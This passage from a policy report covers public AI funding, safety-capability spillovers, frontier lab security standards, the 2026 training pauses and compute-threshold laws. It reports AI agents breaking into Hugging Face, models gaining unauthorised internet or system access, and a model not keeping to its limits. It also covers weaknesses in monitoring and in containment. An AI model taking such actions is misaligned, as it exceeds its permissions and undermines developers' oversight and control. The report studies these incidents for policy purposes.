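Nine teams started work on methods for providing such guarantees in practice, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had also planned to fund specialised machine learning for the second step, but it dropped that plan in late 2025 and put more effort into the mathematical tools, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA (2025) wanted results sooner because it now expected AI to change society sooner, and it chose cybersecurity partly because researchers in that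 field quickly learn whether something works. It has since promised £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, according to ARIA's programme page.

ARIA therefore cancelled the part of its programme most likely to have advanced AI capability. In its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26*, the agency attributes its "bold revisions" in AI to the speed of progress, most of which has been privately funded.

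### Britain's other AI spending

Britain also spends public money on making its AI industry larger and more capable.

| Programme | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Testing and safety research |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million, partly from companies and other countries | Safety research |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million over several years | Mathematical guarantees, now mainly for security |
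| Isambard-AI | About £225 million | A public supercomputer in Bristol |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Investment in British AI companies |
| UK Research and Innovation | £1.6 billion over 2026–2030 | AI research, skills and applications |

The funding in the last row, taken from the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, averages £400 million a year, about six times AISI's budget. Some of it pays for work done on DSIT's behalf, so the rows may overlap.

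Even the larger sums are small by frontier standards. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. A training run that used the whole machine for 100 days could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. The Sovereign AI Unit might help a British company grow, but its £500 million is less than a seventh of what Nvidia reportedly put into Safe Superintelligence in July 2026.

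DSIT set up the Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025, so it now both invests in British AI companies and employs the people who test AI models. This is a conflict of interest, similar to the one at the US Department of Energy, and it will matter more if a company the unit has invested in reaches the frontier.

### Europe's gigafactories

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. It included €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running AI models. The Commission now plans up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that this halves the planned support.

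The EU's supercomputing body sets out the minimum requirements and the EU's contribution per project in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

| | Medium (four planned) | Large (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Full size, in H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power at full size | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
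| EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's money. Only the first phase of funding is firm, with €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from member states. The rest depends on an EU budget for 2028–2034 that politicians haven't yet agreed on.

Public funders promise to buy computing time for five years, and they start paying only when the machines work. A consortium of companies must first raise the money to build the centre, though it can show lenders that it already has a customer. The EU pays at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so a project would need to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC JU expects a whole gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. The companies pay for the building, electricity and staff.

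Researchers, public authorities and businesses, especially smaller ones, will use the computing time that governments buy. In the first contracts, half of that time at medium sites and 60% at large ones goes to people building or adapting models, and the rest goes to ready-made AI services. If a public user needs the whole machine for a very large training run, the operator only has to do its best to provide it.

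Operators can sell the remaining capacity to anyone who passes a screening, including American cloud companies. In a letter (KI Bundesverband, 2026), two German AI associations had objected to the influence those companies might have and asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium dominated by non-European cloud providers. The final rules require an organisation under EU control to lead each project, but they let foreign cloud companies run services on capacity they rent without meeting the EU's full rules on data and control.

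### Delays and doubts

EuroHPC JU opened the competition on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November, then extended it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids was not a strong sign of low interest. The deadline for medium projects is now 4 February 2027, to give governments time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Some time after 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for large projects from 3 December to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

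Several groups are preparing bids. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a bid for linked sites in Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia, and reports that Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that people involved in the bidding worry that very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models.

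The first sites should open within 18 months of signing contracts in 2027. They will be small compared with private ones. xAI's cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 chips in 2025, twice the minimum for a large gigafactory at full size. Together, all seven gigafactories at full size would need at least 930 megawatts, not much more than the first 800 megawatts of OpenAI's Ohio campus, due in 2028.

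One large gigafactory with 100,000 H100 equivalents could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 70% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. A model trained with that much compute would be subject to the EU's legal duties for large models, but the frontier will have advanced by the time anyone can train one there. Operators may build larger sites, though they won't get more EU money for them.

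Some of this capacity would exist without the programme. According to e15, a Czech company that wants to turn its data centre near Prague into a gigafactory is already building the centre and will open it even if its bid fails. The programme is therefore unlikely to make any capability appear sooner worldwide. It could serve its purpose of helping a European developer reach capabilities that others already have, and it may increase the number of companies near the frontier.

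### Does money for safety also buy capability?

The best-known case in which it did is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly because they wanted AI systems to pursue goals that people find hard to write down. To apply it to a language model, developers proceed roughly as follows:

1. They train the model on examples of good answers.
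2. People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one.
3. The developers train a second model to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).
4. They adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

OpenAI tested this on GPT-3 in 2022. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights that had received the extra training to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 originally. The models with extra training were also more truthful and less often toxic. OpenAI used the same approach to make ChatGPT, whose success alarmed Google and brought a lot of money into the industry.

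Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, later defended it by arguing that without the method people would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt afterwards. This is a version of the hardware overhang argument and has the same weakness, which is that society might have used the extra time well. A more persuasive defence is that companies had strong commercial reasons to find a similar method themselves. Even then, safety researchers probably sped up its development.

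To look for a broader pattern, Ren, Basart and colleagues gave dozens of language models a set of capability tests in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results into one score, using the weighted average that captured most of the differences between models. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, on a scale from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

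Scores on tests of moral knowledge and of resistance to common misconceptions both had a correlation of around 0.8 with general capability. The correlation was about −0.5 for a test of whether models behave ruthlessly in text-based games, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. They were also clearly more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. The paper warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, and advised researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability doesn't solve.

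The study compared finished models, so it shows which safety scores rise as models improve for any reason. It didn't test whether safety research advances capability, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. A high correlation between a safety score and capability suggests that a grant to improve that score may be unnecessary because companies will raise it anyway, but not that the grant would make models more capable.

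Some of the same researchers followed their own advice in 2025 with MASK, a test that separates honesty from knowledge. It checks whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty. Public money for honesty research is therefore less likely to pay for improvements that scaling would bring anyway, though a successful method could still have commercial value.

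Jensen and colleagues' model helps show when a spillover into capability matters. Better safety methods raise A, the productivity of safety work, and a spillover also raises B, the productivity of work on performance. If A grows by a factor of a, B grows by a factor of b, and spending stays the same, the odds of safety are multiplied by a × b^(−θ). With θ = 1.5, a method that makes safety work 50% more productive and performance work 20% more productive raises the odds of safety by 14%. If the same method makes performance work 40% more productive, the odds fall by 9%.

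Nobody has measured these quantities for the British programmes. AISI's tests and ARIA's proofs of software security seem unlikely to make models themselves much more capable. The effect of research that keeps AI agents within their limits is harder to judge, because it removes a reason to delay their release. OpenAI shelved a model in 2026 over safety concerns, and a good solution would have let it release that model sooner, but also made it safer.

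### What company money does to public research

OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project paid for a fifth of the first round, though it equals less than two hours of the company's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI wants the money to support independent work, including conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside frontier companies. Funding such work is a sensible use of academics, who rarely have the compute for large experiments, but it leaves much of the research on the newest models to the companies that sell them.

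The project has some protection against interference. Several governments and charities contribute, a separate charity helps to administer OpenAI's grant, and OpenAI has reportedly said that its money doesn't affect which projects win funding. The UK government also appointed an expert advisory board. One of its members, the respected AI security researcher Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. There is no evidence that he has favoured OpenAI, but the overlap makes the project's independence harder to demonstrate.

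Medicine has much more experience with this problem. A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-funded drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. AI safety grants differ in many ways, and most don't fund tests of the funder's own product. AISI does test companies' products, using public money, but it depends on those companies for access, so its staff have a reason to avoid offending them.

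Access can also affect what testers publish. When AISI released its first results in May 2024, it identified five models only by colours such as Red and Purple. The results showed that users could easily prompt all of them to bypass their safeguards, but not which company's model did worst.

Epoch AI had a more serious problem with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions for testing AI. OpenAI paid for the questions and received most of them, along with the answers. The contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote questions hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI withheld some questions so it could check OpenAI's results, and later admitted that it should have insisted on being more open.

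Withholding questions limits cheating, but contributors may still not know who is paying them. A public funder can address that by naming its donors before researchers apply and guaranteeing the researchers' right to publish. It is harder to protect against a donor that doesn't give again. The Alignment Project could replace £5.6 million fairly easily, but AISI has no substitute for early access to a company's model.

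## Secure development environments and their effect on pace

To protect a frontier model from the most capable states, a developer would have to cut its research off from the internet, vet its staff much as an intelligence agency does, and limit how fast data can leave the building. No company is known to work this way yet. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they tightened security, which provides some evidence of how much security slows development.

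### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of the subject use the scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each security level describes a system that can probably stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, 14 of them from frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
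|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep weights encrypted during use |
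| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND counts 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and tampering with equipment before delivery. A company has to defend against all of them, because even one with excellent software can lose its weights to a bribed employee. RAND also recommends independent layers of defence in case some fail, with two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

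The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about the lower security levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued most about measures that would make researchers less productive. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024.

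### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, published a draft standard in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their main requirements are:

- The research network has no connection to the outside world. Systems that use the weights directly sit in smaller "weight enclaves" within it, each in a single building, and run only code that staff have tested and approved.
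- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Staff have to move anything larger on encrypted drives.
- AI chips can prove their identity and keep the weights unreadable even to someone who controls the rest of the computer.
- Employees go through one of five levels of vetting. Only those at the top level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.
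- The rooms have shielding against leaking radio signals and contain no wireless devices.
- Incoming data waits in a separate area until software, and in doubtful cases people, have checked it for content designed to corrupt an AI system.

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one megabit per second, copying it out would take about three months. The same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for a research team. But a service that sends customers a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes a day, and a limit that allowed this would let a thief take the weights in six hours. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had started using them.

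Developers can't meet all of these requirements today. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and new security features take chip makers years to develop. Nobody has a reliable way to detect malicious content in training data either. The draft focuses on human attackers. Many of its measures would also help contain an AI system that breaks its limits, but it doesn't yet include any specifically for that purpose.

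### What it would cost, and where developers are now

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nevo, who led the RAND report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes a two-to-three-year national effort to develop the necessary technology, and thinks the government should own the facilities, with companies helping to run them.

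A large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars even without extra security, so his figure doesn't show how much security adds. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of that. *After Mythos*, from the Washington research group IAPS, recommends a small pilot to find out whether advanced security is feasible and what it would cost. The pilot would run existing models rather than train new ones.

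In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps the most advanced had begun some SL4 measures. Companies don't publish their levels, so this was her informal impression as co-leader of the task force. The same month, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its newest model, but said they did not cover states or sophisticated insiders.

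Published policies are a poor guide to a company's actual security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists protection of model weights as a common component, but the promised protection may be weak. Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for such models.

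### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for doing them well. The pause applied to the newest models OpenAI intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI stopped any work on it that didn't meet its new security requirements. It also told the White House that Astra's release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Work restarted in stages, beginning with safety research, as teams moved it to more secure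 systems. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run restarted on 28 August, though the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September a research model got limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI again stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and also stopped using them internally. Both resumed after 11 days, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This time the company blocked internet access during training.

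Near the end of that second pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

Anthropic also paused work after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks, it stopped training unreleased models on the tasks it considered riskiest. It also stopped letting outsiders test those models' hacking abilities.

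| Developer | Work it paused | Length of pause | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Astra work below the new security standard | Varied, from 7 August | Some small experiments still on hold on 1 September |
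| OpenAI | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use | 11 days | Resumed 1 October, without internet access |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability | No end date given | Still paused on 31 August |

The situation in December is less certain. OpenAI reported on 23 October that its most advanced training was running again, and no later pause appears to have become public. It does not appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced whether it has lifted its remaining restrictions.

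OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning add up to 25 days. Stopping all of OpenAI's progress for that long would have set the company back by about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the index's recent rate of growth. Other research continued during the pauses, but some projects waited much longer than 25 days for secure systems. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was late by "a certain number of weeks". The direct delay was therefore probably weeks rather than months, unless the shelved model would have been a large step forward.

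A delay at OpenAI and Anthropic does not necessarily delay the date when the first developer reaches a capability, because Google might have been first anyway. Two leading developers pausing at about the same time are more likely to delay that date than one pausing alone.

### Slower research

The clearest evidence that security slows research comes from OpenAI, which says its new security requirements came at great cost and caused "delays to frontier research". OpenAI benefits from appearing to make sacrifices for safety, but it also has good reason not to tell investors about delays.

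OpenAI also estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run it. If this applied to all its research, its budget would buy about 17% less useful compute. The earlier estimate was that ten times the compute adds about 15 index points, so this loss would lower the index by 1.2 points, or a month of recent progress. If the overhead stayed at 20%, progress would be delayed once by a month and then continue at its old rate. The actual loss of compute is probably smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its research this way.

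The staff time that security work takes may affect pace more than the compute it uses. From early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and said that this took priority over research where necessary, according to Gizmodo. By comparison, experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in probably used $4–15 million of compute, which is less than a day of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025.

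Full SL5 would slow development far more than these measures. Researchers couldn't write and test code freely inside a weight enclave, and training one model across several sites might become impractical if staff had to carry the data between them. Vetting would also take time. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that a standard government background check can last months or even years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Thiergart thinks that American clearance procedures are too slow for the industry, and that dividing researchers into strictly separate groups would reduce productivity too much.

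Nevo replies that most researchers don't need to read the full weights directly, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. This is plausible for people who build products or run small experiments, but less convincing for those who train the largest models, whose work probably affects the frontier most. How much SL5 would slow work down is still disputed, because nobody has tried to run a frontier laboratory that way.

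### Less for rivals to steal

Good security can also slow a developer's rivals, which might otherwise close the gap by months through theft. Theft doesn't make a capability appear any sooner, because the victim already has it, so preventing theft mainly delays the capability's spread to other groups.

RAND notes at least one case, and perhaps two, in which someone leaked one of the best models of its time. In early 2023 Meta released LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within about a week anyone could download it. No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading American model's weights, so the case for SL5 depends on what states could do and on their strong reasons to try.

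Protecting the weights doesn't protect the methods behind them. Thiergart recounts that a Google engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design, and some discoveries about training are much easier to take. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. To keep such discoveries secret, a developer would need to separate its researchers from one another, which would slow its work more than securing the weights does. Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation whenever its developer sells access to it.

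Better protection against theft could make the leading developer more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes fewer precautions when its lead is small, and would take none if a theft closed the gap. But a developer that expects to keep its discoveries to itself can expect to profit more from them, which gives it more reason to invest in new ones. There is no good evidence about which effect is larger.

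### Permission for riskier work

A secure site may encourage a developer to do things it would otherwise consider too dangerous. The SL5 draft describes its main use as protecting a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to reach that point within a few years, and progress might speed up most then.

OpenAI held back its largest training run until it had met new safety and security requirements, then restarted it, so security work did make more training acceptable in this case. That doesn't make the security work harmful. OpenAI had trained its models with weaker protection before July, so it probably would have done this run anyway if the incident hadn't happened. In that case, the new measures delayed the run and made it safer. They would have sped up development only if OpenAI would otherwise have kept the run on hold for longer.

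SL5 will raise the same question about much more dangerous work. A company might refuse to automate its research while states can easily steal the results, but agree once it has an isolated site. People might then mistake protection against thieves for protection against the AI system itself. Thiergart herself warns that no site could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely and that strong containment would only buy time.

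### Less outside scrutiny

Security measures that keep spies out also make it harder for independent researchers to get in. Under the SL5 draft, visitors to the secure rooms need an escort at all times, and site staff log everything the visitors do. An outside evaluator could still work there, but only with the developer's cooperation. The developer could also refuse to publish embarrassing findings by arguing that they would help attackers, which would sometimes be true.

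In 2026, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found weaknesses, including one in its monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for released models, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review shows that outsiders can examine a frontier developer's security without making the details public, though the public can't yet tell whether the problems are gone.

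Security and secrecy don't always go together. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their incidents, and OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, has published almost nothing about its work. The effect of secrecy on the pace of research is unclear. Developers learn less from each other, which slows them down, but outsiders can't object to a dangerous project until it is finished.

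### Who should pay?

A company whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the harm, because thieves could use the model against other people. Suppose a security measure costs $100 million and reduces the chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion, the measure is worth $50 million to the company and $200 million to others. The company won't buy it, although the total benefit of $250 million is two and a half times the cost.

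Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't can fall behind them. RAND studied how other dangerous industries (nuclear power, chemicals and health care) enforce security rules, and concluded that market forces would not be enough for AI either.

A legal requirement would make the company pay the full $100 million, while a subsidy of a little over $50 million would persuade it to pay the rest. The legal requirement is fairer, because the company creates the danger and profits from it. The requirement also makes frontier development slightly more expensive, whereas a subsidy may pay for security the company would have bought anyway, freeing its own money for chips.

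The case for public money is stronger for defense against foreign states. American nuclear plants pay for their own guards, but regulators don't require them to withstand an attack by a foreign government. AI developers could similarly pay for security up to about SL3 or SL4 and get government help with the rest. The government is best placed to provide faster vetting, mock attacks by its own hackers, and intelligence about foreign threats. It could also pay for research on secure chips and share the results with all developers. None of this help would directly add computing power for training.

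Thiergart suggests rewarding secure developers with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Since power and construction time limit how quickly developers can expand, these rewards would probably speed up frontier training as well as improve security. A government-owned SL5 data centre would do the same if it were built in addition to the sites companies already plan.

This kind of help should therefore come with conditions. A government could require developers to report incidents promptly and to give vetted outside evaluators access to the site. It could also require separate approval for the most dangerous experiments, even at a secure site. If it wanted security without faster development, it could limit the site's training capacity or make the developer give up an equal amount elsewhere.

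Conditions can also make things worse, as when the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the conditions into law instead of leaving each agency to negotiate its own.

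## Laws that make developers report large training programmes

Most frontier AI laws apply once training a single model has used a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶. A rich developer passes either threshold within about a month, so a regulator that wants to follow a training run needs notice before it starts, which none of the three state laws requires.

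### How fast a large cluster reaches the thresholds

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

Dividing an amount of compute by this speed gives the time it takes.

| Training compute | Legal significance | Time on this cluster |
|---|---|---|
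| 10²³ FLOP | The EU's rough test for a general-purpose model | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | About 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | The three state laws count it as a frontier model | About 29 days |
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None | 100 days |

If this developer told the EU two weeks after crossing the lower threshold, the run would already have used nearly six times that amount.

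By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $140 million, if each chip rents for $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed for its V3 model. The European Commission estimates that training a model at its threshold costs tens of millions.

### Five reporting rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, came closer to covering whole training programmes than any of the state laws does. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department about ongoing and planned training of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models did in safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and computing power. The cluster in the example has exactly that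 top speed, so the government would have known about it before its owner trained anything. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when the order was revoked.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for mainly biological data), or a very large cluster | Report training plans, security, test results and clusters | Ongoing; quarterly as proposed | Commerce Department | $10,000 and a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act |
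| EU AI Act | Model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Two weeks for the notification | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model; report incidents | 15 days for incidents | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
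| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, and disclose main owners | 72 hours for incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in New York, with yearly audits from 2028 | 72 hours for incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

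Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, classifies models with "high impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and must publish a list of all models classified this way.

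The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order developers to withdraw models from the European market and impose fines. The largest fine would be about $1.2 billion for a company earning revenue at the rate OpenAI did in the third quarter of 2026. California's maximum fine is $1 million.

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report covers the model's intended uses and risk assessments but need not include the training compute. The state learns about unreleased models mainly from confidential summaries that developers normally submit every three months. These cover any assessments the developers have made of the risks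 from using their own models internally.

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. An AI system that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke this and shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not be reportable, depending on what the agents did to avoid their developer's controls.

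*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that California still has to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. It regards the law as a way to gather evidence, because governments that act early may lock in bad rules while those that wait may leave people unprotected. After a year, California is still making basic choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. One author now works at the state office that receives the reports and another works at Anthropic, so the group knows the law well but is not entirely independent of those the law affects.

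The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Companies design their own safety practices, and the law doesn't require audits or give the state a general right to inspect them. The attorney general can sue over a false statement or a broken promise, but only after learning of it.

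New York's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's but gives regulators more power. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. It also lets the new office adopt further reporting requirements by regulation, which might include questions about compute. California's legislators took rulemaking power out of their bill and asked the Department of Technology for recommendations instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

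Illinois added the missing audit requirement in a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, an outside auditor must check every year whether a large developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The law also sets rules for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

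The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes how an audit would work:

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying.
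3. The auditor reports any serious failures to comply, explains its methods and recommends improvements.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An audit of this kind can reveal that a developer broke its own framework. It is much less useful if the framework is weak, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed it, not whether the model is safe. All three states can also fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to promise little in them.

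### What a compute threshold misses

The thresholds apply to the compute used for one model, but much of a training programme consists of experiments. In a year, the cluster in the example can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Its owner could use nearly all of this to train a dozen experimental models, each with just under 10²⁶ FLOP, and the state laws would not apply to any of them. Each would exceed the EU's threshold, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain.

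A company can also start from another developer's model. SB 53 counts the compute used for later training as well as the original run, but it only covers a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a model. It therefore doesn't seem to cover a company that improves a Chinese open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however much compute the original run took.

The EU has a separate test for such companies. It generally treats them as providers of a new model if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For a model the size of Grok 4, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 17 times the EU's threshold for a model trained from scratch. The Commission can still look at individual cases, so companies that use less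 than a third are not completely exempt.

Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model after it is trained. Developers can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies on one problem. Two companies with identical models may have very different capabilities if one has many more chips available to run them.

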